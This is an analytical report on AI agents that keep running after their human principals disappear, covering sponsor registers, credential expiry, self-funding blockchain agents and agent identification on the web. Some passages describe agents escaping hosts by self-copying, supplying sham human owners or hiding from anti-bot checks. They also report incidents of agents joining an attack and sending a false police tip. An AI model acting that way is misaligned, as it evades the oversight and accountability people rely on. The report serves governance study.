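### Sponsors in name only

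Microsoft describes the typical sponsor as a product manager, team lead or someone similar who understands the agent's purpose. But if a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that user becomes the sponsor by default. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* explains that administrators are exempt from this default so that they do not end up responsible for every agent they set up. A company can therefore meet the sponsor requirement without anyone having thought about who should be responsible.

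The creator at least knows what the agent does, but the manager who inherits it may not. When the credit controller leaves, her manager gets an email about an agent that chases invoices, perhaps on the same morning as a dozen other messages about her departure. Switching the agent off might upset customers or delay payments, while leaving it on causes no immediate problems, so most managers would probably leave it on. Two years later the manager leaves as well, and the agent passes to someone who never worked with the credit controller.

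Automatic succession also removes the evidence that an agent has been orphaned. Before the transfer, a search for sponsors who had left could have found the agent. Afterward, its sponsor is a current employee with an active account, so the agent looks properly supervised. In this respect, a silent transfer may be worse than no transfer, because a vacant sponsor position would be visible.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a stricter register in which each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that the purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A manager who inherited an agent would then also inherit an explanation of what it is for. But renewal can become a habit, and a manager who understands nothing about an inherited agent can still renew it every year.

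Some sponsors may leave without triggering anything. Entra accepts guest users as sponsors, and the HR department may have no leaving date for a consultant on a short contract. Naming a group as sponsor avoids dependence on one person, but each member may assume someone else is watching the agent.

### Beyond the directory

The directory can show that an agent has lost its sponsor only if the company knows about the agent. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, from 2026, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments. *Who Can Say No?* also reports that only one organization in five had a process for retiring agents, but it treats the figures as rough because a vendor of control tools paid for them.

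In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving older Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID. It can also detect some agents installed on employees' computers and list the device and user associated with each. Those entries are useful leads, but they do not show that anyone has agreed to be responsible for the agent. Microsoft also warns that if administrators disable agent identities across the whole organization, teams may turn to other kinds of account that are harder to monitor.

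The approach fails more completely when the organization itself collapses. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the sponsor's name is an attribute in the deploying organization's own part of the directory. The timber merchant cannot look there to see who sponsored the joinery's purchasing agent, and a small workshop may never have had a personnel department to record departures.

In a larger company, the workflow would pass agents from departing employees to managers who were also about to leave, until it reached someone with no manager. A liquidator who took over the directory in time could query for disabled owners and get a list of agents to shut down, which most liquidators would otherwise lack, but only if they knew such a list existed. Once nobody paid for the directory, agents that needed its tokens would presumably lose access. The joinery's agent would not lose access this way, because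 its credential came from the deployer.

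## The case for refusing service to agents without a valid principal on record

Finding an orphaned agent takes someone willing to look, and a collapsed company has nobody left to look. Refusing service is meant to make the search unnecessary. If an agent's authority expired when it lost its principal, and businesses refused agents without authority, an orphaned agent could do little damage even if nobody knew about it.

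*Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal and technical paper from November 2026, argues in detail for making registration a condition of any significant economic activity, just as a company must be registered before it can trade and a car before it can use a public road. An agent with no responsible person attached could not enter the lawful economy, "so the question of who answers for it does not arise".

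Refusing service is a reasonable way to handle agents that never had a principal. The joinery's purchasing agent is a harder case, because it had a valid principal when it registered and lost it later. The rule stops such an agent only if some part of its registration later becomes invalid.

### How an agent's authority could run out

The paper's design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, requires every registered agent to have at least one identified legal person behind it, so an agent whose ownership is unclear cannot be registered. The registrar keeps a record of the person's identity, but the public entry leaves out the name. The entry shows that the agent is registered and has not been revoked, and that an identified person is behind it.

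The agent also carries a credential stating what it may do. A "control plane", a service that holds the agent's full legal record, issues the credential with set limits, such as an expiry date. Two programs, which the paper calls legal interlocks, enforce it. The agent's own interlock checks each significant act against the principal's written rules beforehand, and can allow it, block it, or refer it to the control plane or a responsible person. The counterparty's interlock refuses any agent whose credential has expired or has been reported revoked. If news of a revocation arrives late, the expiry date limits how long the counterparty can keep accepting the credential.

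A principal can add a call-home clause, which makes the agent contact the control plane at set intervals and records missed calls. In the paper's example, an agent that buys movie tickets has to call five times in every 24 hours to ask how many to buy, and it buys none if it gets no answer.

This would stop an orphaned agent if only the principal can answer the call. The ticket buyer, for example, would stop within about a day of the principal's death. But if the control plane answers automatically, the call shows only that two pieces of software are still running. Expiry has the same weakness if the control plane renews credentials automatically, as the joinery's deployer did.

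Much of the design also makes the principal less necessary from day to day. It is meant to let one person supervise far more agents than they could watch, so principals write down their decisions in advance and the interlock applies them to each act. Only cases the rules don't settle go to a person, and according to the paper, these should become rarer as the system learns. This is useful when the principal is asleep, but the rules also keep working in the same way after the principal has died.

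### The joinery's agent under these rules

The paper leaves the time limits to the parties. Suppose the joinery's agent has a 90-day credential that one of the owners must renew, and the owners dissolve the company 30 days after the last renewal. For the next 60 days the agent's authority is intact, and the timber merchant's software accepts its orders. The first invoice falls due after 30 days, so the merchant would probably discover the dissolution about a month before the credential expired.

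Expiry does more good if the agent only buys prepaid market reports, because no unpaid invoice would give it away.

After the credential expires, the agent tries to order screws, and its own interlock blocks the order. The merchant sees only that a regular customer has stopped buying. If the agent's interlock failed, the merchant's interlock would refuse the order and log the refusal, and an attentive sales clerk might wonder why. The missed calls and unanswered requests for approval go to the joinery's account on the control plane, where only the former owners are likely to read them.

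The control plane's operator could notice the pattern. The paper says operators should have a duty to keep records accurate and confidential, but an operator could do that without ever checking the records for signs that a customer had gone. If the control plane revokes the agent's authority, the public register shows the revocation under the agent's identifier but does not show the joinery's name, so someone would need the identifier to look it up.

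The paper also lists "a change in legal status" among the events that can trigger revocation, and its register is meant to work with other registers. A link to the register of companies might therefore end the agent's authority within days of the dissolution, which would be much better than waiting for the credential to expire. But comparing registered agents with dissolved companies is still a search, even when automated, and refusing service was supposed to make searching unnecessary.

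### Stopping an orphaned agent without finding it

In the 90-day example, the agent's orders stop, but quite possibly nobody learns that the agent exists. That may not matter to the merchant, but it might matter to the joinery's creditors, who could have a claim on the agent's prepaid balance, and to anyone whose personal details the agent stores.

The agent may also have created sub-agents. Revoking its authority invalidates every credential derived from its own, so registered sub-agents lose theirs without anyone having to trace them one by one. A copy made outside the scheme has no derived credential to lose, and can still deal with any business that does not ask for one.

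### Incentives instead of exclusion

Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest a much milder rule. Companies that handle payments for agents could limit how often an agent without an ID can transact, but it should still have access to services. Services could also reward identification by letting agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. These measures would slow down an orphaned agent that had no ID. But an orphaned agent whose old ID still worked would get full service and skip the CAPTCHAs, because the measures do not test whether the principal is still there.

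Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, borrows from company law and proposes three levels of registration:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration turns the agent into a legal object with defined attributes. It offers protections such as limited liability, which courts could set aside as a means of enforcement.
- Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a Ricardian contract, a contract that both people and software can read, for resolving disputes.

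Werbach hopes the legal protections will persuade people to register voluntarily. The records would then help insurers price the risk, and the market would sustain itself without a government mandate.

The bond is the most useful part for someone harmed by an orphaned agent, because it can pay them even if the principal is gone. It might also reveal that the principal is gone, since a bonding company that charged a yearly premium would notice when the payments stopped and could withdraw its guarantee. But Werbach would have the bond posted through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. If the contract only locked up a deposit, there would be no premium, and so no missed payment to reveal the principal's absence.

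In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's bill S. 5051 would require some agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission before acting as a user's representative (DLA Piper, 2026). The agents' providers would certify that they meet duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity, and the platforms the bill covers would have to let registered agents function (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Because the certification concerns the provider, it would remain valid after a user's death. A platform might then have to keep serving an orphaned agent because its provider was in good standing.

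### Businesses that do not check

*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that refusal works only where counterparties take part, and that the benefit grows with the share of participants who register. Simulations to measure the effect had begun, but the paper reported no results. Participation could be patchy, because even the August 2026 workshop design described in AI Frontiers lets a counterparty ignore identity entirely, and some agents run on infrastructure that checks nothing.

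Supporters can reply that businesses have their own reasons to check agents. The paper reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, partly because they have no agreed way to verify an agent or decide who is liable for it. Contract law offers another reason. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man was still bound to a trader who did not know that the man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority. The paper argues that if a contract requires a trader to check an agent's credential and the trader goes ahead after the check fails, the trader will struggle to claim the same protection.

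Both examples show that businesses check when a mistake would cost them money. But the banks are also turning away agents whose principals are easy to reach, and a company that is paid in advance for market reports loses nothing by serving an orphaned agent. The agents that attract the fewest complaints are therefore also likely to deal with the businesses that have the least reason to refuse them.

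Pressure from a few large companies might help agent credentials spread. Chan and colleagues point out that encrypted web connections became normal without central enforcement, partly because browser and search engine companies pushed for them. Payment companies might push for agent credentials in the same way, since they handle purchases from sellers who would never check credentials themselves.

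Businesses would also have to agree on what counts as a valid registration. *Solo-Agent-Earn Registration* (2026), an individual's IETF draft rather than an adopted internet standard, would let agents without an owner register by paying. An orphaned agent with money left could presumably buy a new registration when its old one lapsed.

### Agents that keep running after their authority lapses

An agent may keep running after everyone refuses to serve it. The joinery paid for three years of hosting, so its agent could spend the remaining months trying to place orders and running up charges for the model it uses. A subscription it took out earlier may also keep charging a stored card, because renewals require no action from the agent.

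The paper proposes connecting revocation to the controls on the computer where the agent runs, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, which confines agents to a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace. Deleting the sandbox keeps a frozen agent from resuming. The system would record when the agent's authority ended and when the program stopped, so investigators could measure the gap. This is a good solution for hosts that install the connection, but on any other host the agent could keep running after revocation until its prepaid hosting runs out.

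### Living principals who miss a deadline

A short expiry period stops orphaned agents sooner, but living principals must renew more often and so may miss more renewals. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 agents whose living principals miss one renewal in a hundred, with no automatic renewal.

| Renewal period | Longest an orphaned agent keeps its authority | Average | Living principals' missed renewals per year |
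|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 12 months | 6 months | 10 |
| Three months | 3 months | 6 weeks | 40 |
| One month | 1 month | 2 weeks | 120 |
| One week | 7 days | 3.5 days | 520 |

If another five agents lost their principals during the year, monthly renewal would interrupt service to living principals 24 times for every orphaned agent it stopped. Some of those interruptions could be serious. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes setting may cause large economic losses.

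The paper therefore allows for responses short of a complete cutoff. The parties can agree on notice periods and time to fix problems before revocation takes effect, or reduce what the agent may do without ending its authority. The joinery's agent, for instance, might lose the power to place new orders but still be able to cancel existing ones. The paper leaves the details of its planned formal rules for grace periods and reinstatement to a later paper. Extra time helps the orphaned agent too, and a two-week grace period would add two weeks to every figure in the table's second and third columns.

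A missed deadline is weak evidence that a principal has gone, but a credential that stays expired for weeks is stronger evidence. A principal who still needs the agent will usually notice that it has stopped working and renew the credential. After a month or two, most credentials still expired will belong to agents whose principals are gone or no longer want them. The operator of a control plane could list these agents from its own records without waiting for a complaint, but it would need some other reason to do so, because refusing service doesn't require a list.

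## The case that identifiers fail when the principal is gone

Every proposal so far needs a living person to renew a credential, take over a sponsorship or answer a notice. Hu and Fangting argue that AI governance in general has this weakness, because identifiers, oversight and liability all depend on "a principal who persists, watches, and can be found". The principal receives complaints from others, and also notices when an agent starts behaving differently and corrects it.

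If the principal dies and the agent runs on a company's servers, the deployer can often step in. The objection is strongest for agents that have no deployer and pay their own running costs, the kind Hu and Fangting write about.

### Agents that pay their own bills

A public blockchain is a ledger that thousands of independent computers copy and check, so no single company can rewrite it or close an account on it. An account, or wallet, belongs in practice to whoever has its private key. An agent with the key can collect payment for trades or market analysis and spend the money on the computing it needs, which Hu and Fangting call a "digital metabolism". If the wallet runs out of money, the agent freezes, but anyone can revive it by sending more, even decades later.

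Usually the agent's owner also has a key and takes the profits. But a developer can have the agent generate its keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. After that, nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can extract the keys or sign in its place.

When the owner dies, the agent's keys don't expire and the blockchain network keeps processing its payments. The timber merchant found out about the joinery because an invoice went unpaid, but an agent that covers its costs from its own earnings might never miss a payment. The owner's family might have a death certificate and a court order but nobody to serve them on.

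The agent may also drift as its memory grows, newer models replace older ones, and the market rewards whatever makes money. Hu and Fangting expect that, with no owner to correct it, the agent will eventually stop doing what the owner intended. A record of its purpose would then be as out of date as the owner's name.

### A fictional standard from 2035

The paper is speculative design, which explores a problem by designing something for an imagined future. Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, ERC-42424, dated February 20, 2035, in the format developers use to agree on rules for Ethereum, a large public blockchain. They developed the scenario as a game between a side that writes rules and a side that attacks them, and used large language models to help play both. The game shows how an inheritance rule could fail, but provides no evidence of how often it would.

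| Stage | What happens | What exists today | What the stage assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An owner launches an agent that earns its own running costs | Agent wallets, sealed keys, computing for sale in cryptocurrency | Steady profits without human help |
| 2 | The owner dies or loses the keys, and the agent carries on | Blockchains that do not register deaths | An agent that stays solvent and online |
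| 3 | A rule requires a human owner and an heir, and proof of death triggers the transfer | A proposal for wills that pass on digital tokens | A death register for blockchains, reliable proof that an owner is human, and general compliance |
| 4 | Attackers report living owners dead or suppress reports of real deaths | Forgery and bribery | The death register from stage 3 |
| 5 | The rule-makers demand more witnesses and give owners time to object | Dispute periods for facts reported to a blockchain | Witnesses who are hard to corrupt |
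| 6 | An agent supplies its own sham owner | People who will lend their identity for money | An agent that plans the deception and gets past strict identity checks |

### How close self-funding agents are

Many parts for the first two stages are already available. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists several tools that let agents manage wallets. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, point out that some services accept cryptocurrency as payment for using AI models and don't require an account. Developers have also tried sealed keys in an agent called tee_hee_he. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), secure hardware confined the credentials for the agent's wallet and X account, so no developer could act as the agent during the run. The loss of control was meant to be temporary, and the design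 included a timed release for recovering the credentials.

Steady profits are harder. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for an agent to fund itself over a given period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent that matched both figures would have about $32 a week left for its other costs.

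In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, mainly because agents could not earn reliably over long periods. Agents have improved since then, so this obstacle has probably shrunk.

A profitable agent would still depend on its host, because whoever runs the server can shut the agent down. Sealed keys don't prevent this, since a host that cannot read the keys can still unplug the machine. *VET Your Agent* (2025) calls today's autonomous agents autonomous "only in name" for a similar reason. To escape its hosts, an agent would have to copy itself to new servers faster than others could shut the copies down.

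### Proving that an owner has died

In theory, an agent that follows the fictional standard always has an owner. Once the owner's death is confirmed, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property.

All of this depends on proving that the principal has died. Hu and Long, whose paper is also speculative design, explain that a living person can prove they are alive with one digital signature, but other people must always report a death. They would accept evidence such as official registers, human witnesses and a long run of missed check-ins. Weaker evidence would mean a longer wait, and any authenticated sign of life would stop the process. They concede that the system would still eventually declare some missing but living people dead.

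In the fourth stage of the game, attackers bribe witnesses to report a living owner dead, and the standard then transfers that owner's agents. Other attackers suppress reports of real deaths so that whoever has the dead owner's keys can keep collecting the profits. Suppressed reports are the bigger problem for finding orphaned agents, because the register still shows a living owner. Hu and Fangting also warn that automatic transfers on death create a financial motive for murder, although life insurance does too.

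The rule-makers respond by requiring several independent witnesses, each with a deposit to lose, and by giving the supposedly dead owner time to object. Blockchain services already use such dispute periods. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes UMA's Optimistic Oracle, which supplies blockchains with facts about the outside world and allows 48 hours for challenges. The answers people submit are right 98.2% of the time, which may be accurate enough for settling bets but not for declaring people dead. An owner in intensive care could easily miss a 48-hour deadline.

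### An agent with a sham owner

The final stage draws on Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of agents that commit crimes by hiring people who may not know what they are taking part in. Hu and Fangting imagine such an agent hiring people to help it pass the checks and acquire a false human identity. The agent also names one of its own wallets as heir, so when its real owner dies, it in effect inherits itself. The register then shows a verified human owner who does not exist.

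There is already a market for part of this deception. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job offers on a site where agents can hire people, and found four that sought someone to stand in for another person. That is still far from an agent planning the whole deception for its own benefit and keeping it up for years.

Hu and Fangting stop here because they expect better fakes to defeat every stronger identity check. But a beatable check can still be useful if getting around it costs more than a registration is worth. Most orphaned agents would also probably not try to evade the check. The joinery's purchasing agent, for example, would keep presenting its old credential.

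### Dead, invented and absent principals

The objection combines three claims: that a record can outlive the person it names, that the named person may never have existed, and that some agents never had a principal. These claims have different consequences for searching a register and for holding someone accountable.

After a principal dies, a record that names them leaves no one to hold accountable, apart from any claim on their estate. A searcher can still use the record to find orphaned agents by looking for the name in a list of deaths.

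If the principal is invented, the name will never appear in death records and a court has nobody to summon. If a real person was paid to lend their name, a search of death records still fails because that person is alive, but the police have someone to question. Krook would go further and make hired people strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

Agents that never had a principal leave a victim in the same position as orphaned agents do, though they are not orphaned in the strict sense. A possible example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue digital tokens and produce offspring. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that an agent there could produce two new agents once its tokens reached a total value of $500,000, and that the token holders voted on what the offspring would be like. It is hard to say which of these voters, if any, should answer for the offspring.

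Hu and Long describe an agent that starts work only when its principal dies, to carry out the principal's will. Its record would name a dead person from the agent's first day of work. For now, Hu and Long's website only lets people draft such wills and simulate the results.

If an agent has no principal, no one can be held accountable for it, but whether a search can still find it depends on the register. If the register allows a blank owner field, a searcher can list the agents with blank fields in seconds. If it requires a name, people who launch agents without a principal will either leave them unregistered or invent a name.

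The objection is largely right about accountability. It is much weaker as a claim about finding orphaned agents, because there it applies only if the principal is invented or a hired stand-in, or if the agent is missing from the register.

### Owners, guardians and orphans

Leibo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from law. They consider a rule requiring every AI to have an identifiable person or company as its owner or guardian. An owner has the right to sell, change or destroy the AI. A guardian has duties toward the AI and manages its affairs much as a board manages a company's.

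Neither ownership nor guardianship works if nobody can identify the person responsible for the AI. An AI that its owner no longer controls is like escaped property, and an AI whose guardian disappears is what Leibo and colleagues call an "orphan". When an owner dies, the property normally passes to somebody, even if the new owner has never heard of it. But a guardian's duties usually end when the guardian dies, so somebody has to notice the vacancy and appoint a replacement.

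Like Arbel and his coauthors with their A-corp, Leibo and colleagues would give such an AI its own legal status. They model this on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owner cannot be reached. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or revoke the registration that lets it trade. They also suggest requiring agents to have capital or insurance in advance, which would serve the same purpose as Werbach's bond.

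This would make an identifier useful even without the principal, because a court needs to know which agent it is acting against. But officials cannot seize a wallet whose keys nobody can extract the way they can seize a ship in a harbor. They would need help from a company, such as the agent's model provider or the issuer of a stablecoin, a digital token tied to the value of an ordinary currency. Hu and Fangting accept that stablecoin issuers could freeze an ownerless agent's funds, but they think this would contain the agent without shutting it down.

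### Companies, old records and heirs

Supporters of identifiers can reply that most agents depend on a company that is easy to find. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Twenty-three of the agents were entirely closed source, so their users could not easily run them without the company. If one of these agents lost its principal, a company could still cut it off. But the index includes only public products that are popular or come from major developers, so it would leave out a homemade trading agent with its own wallet.

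Another reply is that a record naming a dead principal is still evidence, because it can lead an investigator to an executor, a business partner or the deployer. It also helps investigators distinguish orphaned agents from those whose operators are hiding. MJ Rathbun's operator was alive and reading the agent's messages, but nobody outside could tell. If a record had named someone who died a year earlier, investigators could have stopped waiting for a reply and gone to the host.

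The most practical reply is to name a successor in advance. If the joinery's owners had named their accountant when they signed up, the deployer could have contacted the accountant after the owners' email stopped working. In 2025, Ethereum developers published ERC-7878, a proposal for wills that cover digital tokens. The owner names executors and an inheritor, the executors announce the death, and the tokens pass to the inheritor after a waiting period. Hu and Fangting's fictional standard extends this to agents, which would keep trading during the wait. They do not say what happens to an agent that no heir will accept.

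*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes another option for owners who lose their keys, a wallet they can recover with the help of people they know. The same arrangement might help a family after the owner dies, but somebody has to set it up beforehand. It would not work for sealed keys unless the developer had included a way to release them, as tee_hee_he's developer did.

An expiry date would be simpler than naming an heir, because nobody would have to prove that the owner had died. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends combining agents' wallets with spending policies and with controls outside the blockchain. A spending policy could stop payments unless the owner signed once a year.

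Hu and Fangting point out, however, that nobody can force an owner on an open blockchain to adopt such rules. Owners who name an heir or set an expiry date are probably the careful ones, who would have been more likely to shut down their agents anyway.

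## Would abandoned agents be registered in the first place?

People who plan for an agent's future are probably also the people who would register it. A register could therefore include most agents and still miss most of the orphaned ones.

The joinery's purchasing agent was easy to register because its hosting company handled the registration. Suppose instead that a student downloads free agent software and sets it up to look for cheap concert tickets on a rented server, paid for two years in advance. No company gives this agent an identifier, and the student has no particular reason to ask for one. A few months later, the student has forgotten about the agent.

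An owner who has forgotten an agent can still answer a complaint about it, so the agent is not yet an orphan. But if the student dies, or stops using the email address on the server account, no colleague or heir will know there is anything to switch off.

Hobby agents, trial agents and agents that people run themselves may be easier to abandon and less likely to be registered. Testing this hypothesis would require abandonment rates for different kinds of agent, but the published measurements of how agents identify themselves do not cover abandonment.

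Many abandoned agents could turn out to be registered. Many self-run agents will stop when their owner closes a laptop or runs out of prepaid credit for the model, whereas a company's agent may keep running on a contract that renews automatically. Trial agents would also be registered if the provider automatically assigns an identifier to every free account, including those that people try once and never open again. But the record for a trial agent might contain only a throwaway email address, which would make its owner hard to identify.

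### How low coverage changes the count

All the figures here are illustrative. Take 1,000 orphaned agents, and suppose that 30% are in a register, that 80% of those records name the right principal, and that somebody eventually tries to contact half of those principals and discovers that they are gone. The number of orphaned agents that surface is then

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 120

Someone who knew only that the register covered 70% of all agents would use that figure instead and predict 280. Coverage also limits the benefit of improving the records. Even if every record were accurate and somebody contacted every principal, they would find only 300 of the 1,000 orphaned agents.

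A register can easily cover 70% of all agents and only 30% of orphans. Imagine 100,000 agents. Companies host 75,000 of them, and 90% of these have a record. People run the other 25,000 themselves, and 10% of these have a record. In total 70,000 agents are registered, which is 70%. How many of the 1,000 orphans are registered depends on how much more often self-run agents lose their principals:

| Rate at which self-run agents become orphans, compared with hosted ones | Hosted orphans | Self-run orphans | Orphans with a record | Orphans that surface |
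|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 750 | 250 | 700 | 280 |
| Three times as high | 500 | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Nine times as high | 250 | 750 | 300 | 120 |

The general formula is

coverage of orphans = Σ(n × r × c) / Σ(n × r)

where n is the number of agents in each group, r is the share of them that are orphans, and c is the share with a record. Coverage of all agents leaves out r, so it gives the right answer only if r is unrelated to c.

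The ninefold difference in this example is between two low rates, with 3% of self-run agents orphaned and 0.33% of hosted ones. The table's figures hold only if registration and abandonment are unrelated within each group. If careful owners in both groups register their agents and remember to shut them down, coverage of orphans will be even lower.

### How many agents identify themselves to websites

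The closest measured equivalent of coverage is how often agents identify themselves to the websites they visit. The latest AI Agent Index (Staufer and colleagues), which describes 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025, found that only seven published both a fixed range of internet addresses and a fixed user-agent string, the short text that identifies a program, for websites to check. Six others used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked human. For 21 of the 30, the Index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

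The Index relies on public documents rather than tests, so some products may disclose more than their documentation suggests. But it leaves out small projects. The companies it covers have more staff and more reputation to protect than a student with a rented server, so hobby agents probably identify themselves less often. Some owners may choose software that hides their agents. Browser Use, an agent in the Index with an open-source version, advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

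A user-agent string is also weak evidence, because anyone can copy it. Since 2025, several large companies have begun to use a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes how it works:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed location on a web domain it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds a pointer to the public one.
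3. The website, or a security company in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that the request came from whoever holds the private key for that domain. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, proposed the method in May 2025. The specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), became a working-group draft at the IETF, the main internet standards body, on September 1, 2026, but it is not yet a finished standard.

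Adoption is uneven, and the signature usually identifies a technology company:

| Company | Requests it signs | Party the signature identifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those of ChatGPT Agent, the only product in the Index that signed its requests | OpenAI |
| Google | A subset of those from its Google-Agent, as an experiment | Google |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, where customers run their own agents | Amazon, with separate keys for customers planned |
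| Meta | A small number of those from its Muse assistant and a search crawler | Meta |

Meta's entry is the newest. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the security company DataDome, noticed signatures that had begun around October 12 without an announcement from Meta. Segura concluded that websites still need other ways to detect Meta's agents, because so few requests carry a signature. DataDome sells such detection, but Google similarly tells websites to treat its own agent's signatures as a supplement to address checks.

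Arkose Labs, a fraud prevention vendor, classified the AI agent sessions it observed in the third quarter of 2026 as legitimate or not. Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, a contributor article in VentureBeat, that 97.7% of the legitimate sessions carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose Labs' *Personal AI Like Muse Is Already Your Customer* describes the result as fewer than 3% of legitimate sessions carrying a verified signature.

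The figure depends on Arkose's own definition of a legitimate agent and leaves out the 22.6% of agent sessions that did not meet it. The quarter also ended before Meta began signing. Even so, the true share is unlikely to have been high, since the result fits the Index, where one product in 30 signed its requests.

### Why the measured share could rise without covering orphans

The Index counts products, Arkose counts sessions, and the security company HUMAN Security counts requests, but none of them counts agents. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that Muse made more than half of the agent requests HUMAN observed in one month. If Meta signed everything Muse sends, the signed share of that traffic would rise above 50%, even if no hobby agent gained an identifier.

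The student's ticket agent might visit a few websites once a day. It would hardly affect a count of requests, and the Index would not include it. Orphaned agents that do little are the hardest to find through complaints, and they also affect these statistics the least.

A signature can identify the platform behind an agent without identifying the principal. Cloudflare has a "signed agents" category for agents that individual users direct. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the platform that runs the agent or its browser signs the requests. A timber merchant that received a signed request would learn which platform to contact, but the platform would have to find the customer in its own files.

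Data from inside organizations are also discouraging. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the codes that give software access to a service. An agent on a shared key may have no record of its own, even at a company with a well-kept directory. Because the survey counts organizations rather than agents, it cannot show what share of agents lack a record.

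### Recognizing an agent that has no identifier

Websites can sometimes detect what kind of agent is visiting even if the agent does not identify itself. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test website for *Whose Agent Are You?* and sent six kinds of agent to it, along with human visitors and three traditional web crawlers. Three of the agents were commercial (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), and three used open-source software (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern).

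The website recorded the timing of requests, how each visitor set up an encrypted connection, the technical headers it sent, and its clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. AutoGen was easy to distinguish by its inconsistent user-agent strings, and Browser Use by combinations of headers that break the rules browsers follow. Claude and Gemini looked almost identical at the network level but moved the mouse and pressed keys differently. A simple classifier that used all four kinds of evidence identified every type correctly. After only three requests, it was much less reliable, with an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications) of just over 60%.

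The classifier got its perfect score in a controlled experiment with a short list of candidates, and real traffic will include modified software that is new to it. The method could still improve estimates of coverage. A large website could count the visits that appear to come from Browser Use or AutoGen and check how many carry a signature, which would give a separate coverage estimate for software that people can run themselves.

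Fingerprinting does much less to find the principal. If the fingerprint matches ChatGPT, the website's operator can complain to OpenAI, which can look up the account. If it matches Browser Use, the operator knows which program the visitor is running, but thousands of unrelated people can download that program, and its makers may not know who they are. Fingerprinting is therefore most useful for agents that already have a deployer, which are also the ones most likely to have a record.

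### Three operators and how they came to light

In three incidents from 2026, investigators or companies linked agents to their operators without a general register. None of the agents is known to have been an orphan. The operators were OpenAI and Anthropic in two of the incidents and a living person in the third.

The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators had traced it to OpenAI by August, when Hadfield and colleagues reported the link. That month, the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another and about 700 that had joined the attack. Details such as the agents' reasoning would normally come from the operator's own logs, and outsiders could hardly have reconstructed them from the traffic that reached Hugging Face.

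Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to look for its source. The operator disclosed the connection itself. Anthropic described such incidents in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

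MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an article attacking a Matplotlib maintainer, is the closest of the three to a hobby project. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, and the main evidence about how the agent worked is the operator's own description. If the operator had died the day after the article appeared, that description would not exist, and the maintainer would have faced an agent with its own accounts and no known owner.

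In the two company cases, the operator had records and staff to examine them. A deployer could also examine an orphaned agent's logs, because they remain after the user is gone. For a self-run agent, the logs may be on the same forgotten server as the agent.

### What self-run agents would need

To identify a self-run agent through Web Bot Auth, a person needs a key pair, software that signs with it, and a permanent web address for publishing the public key. The address is an obstacle. Singh (2026) points out in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* that individuals and small organizations often run agents from home connections, temporary cloud servers or their own devices, and may have no stable website.

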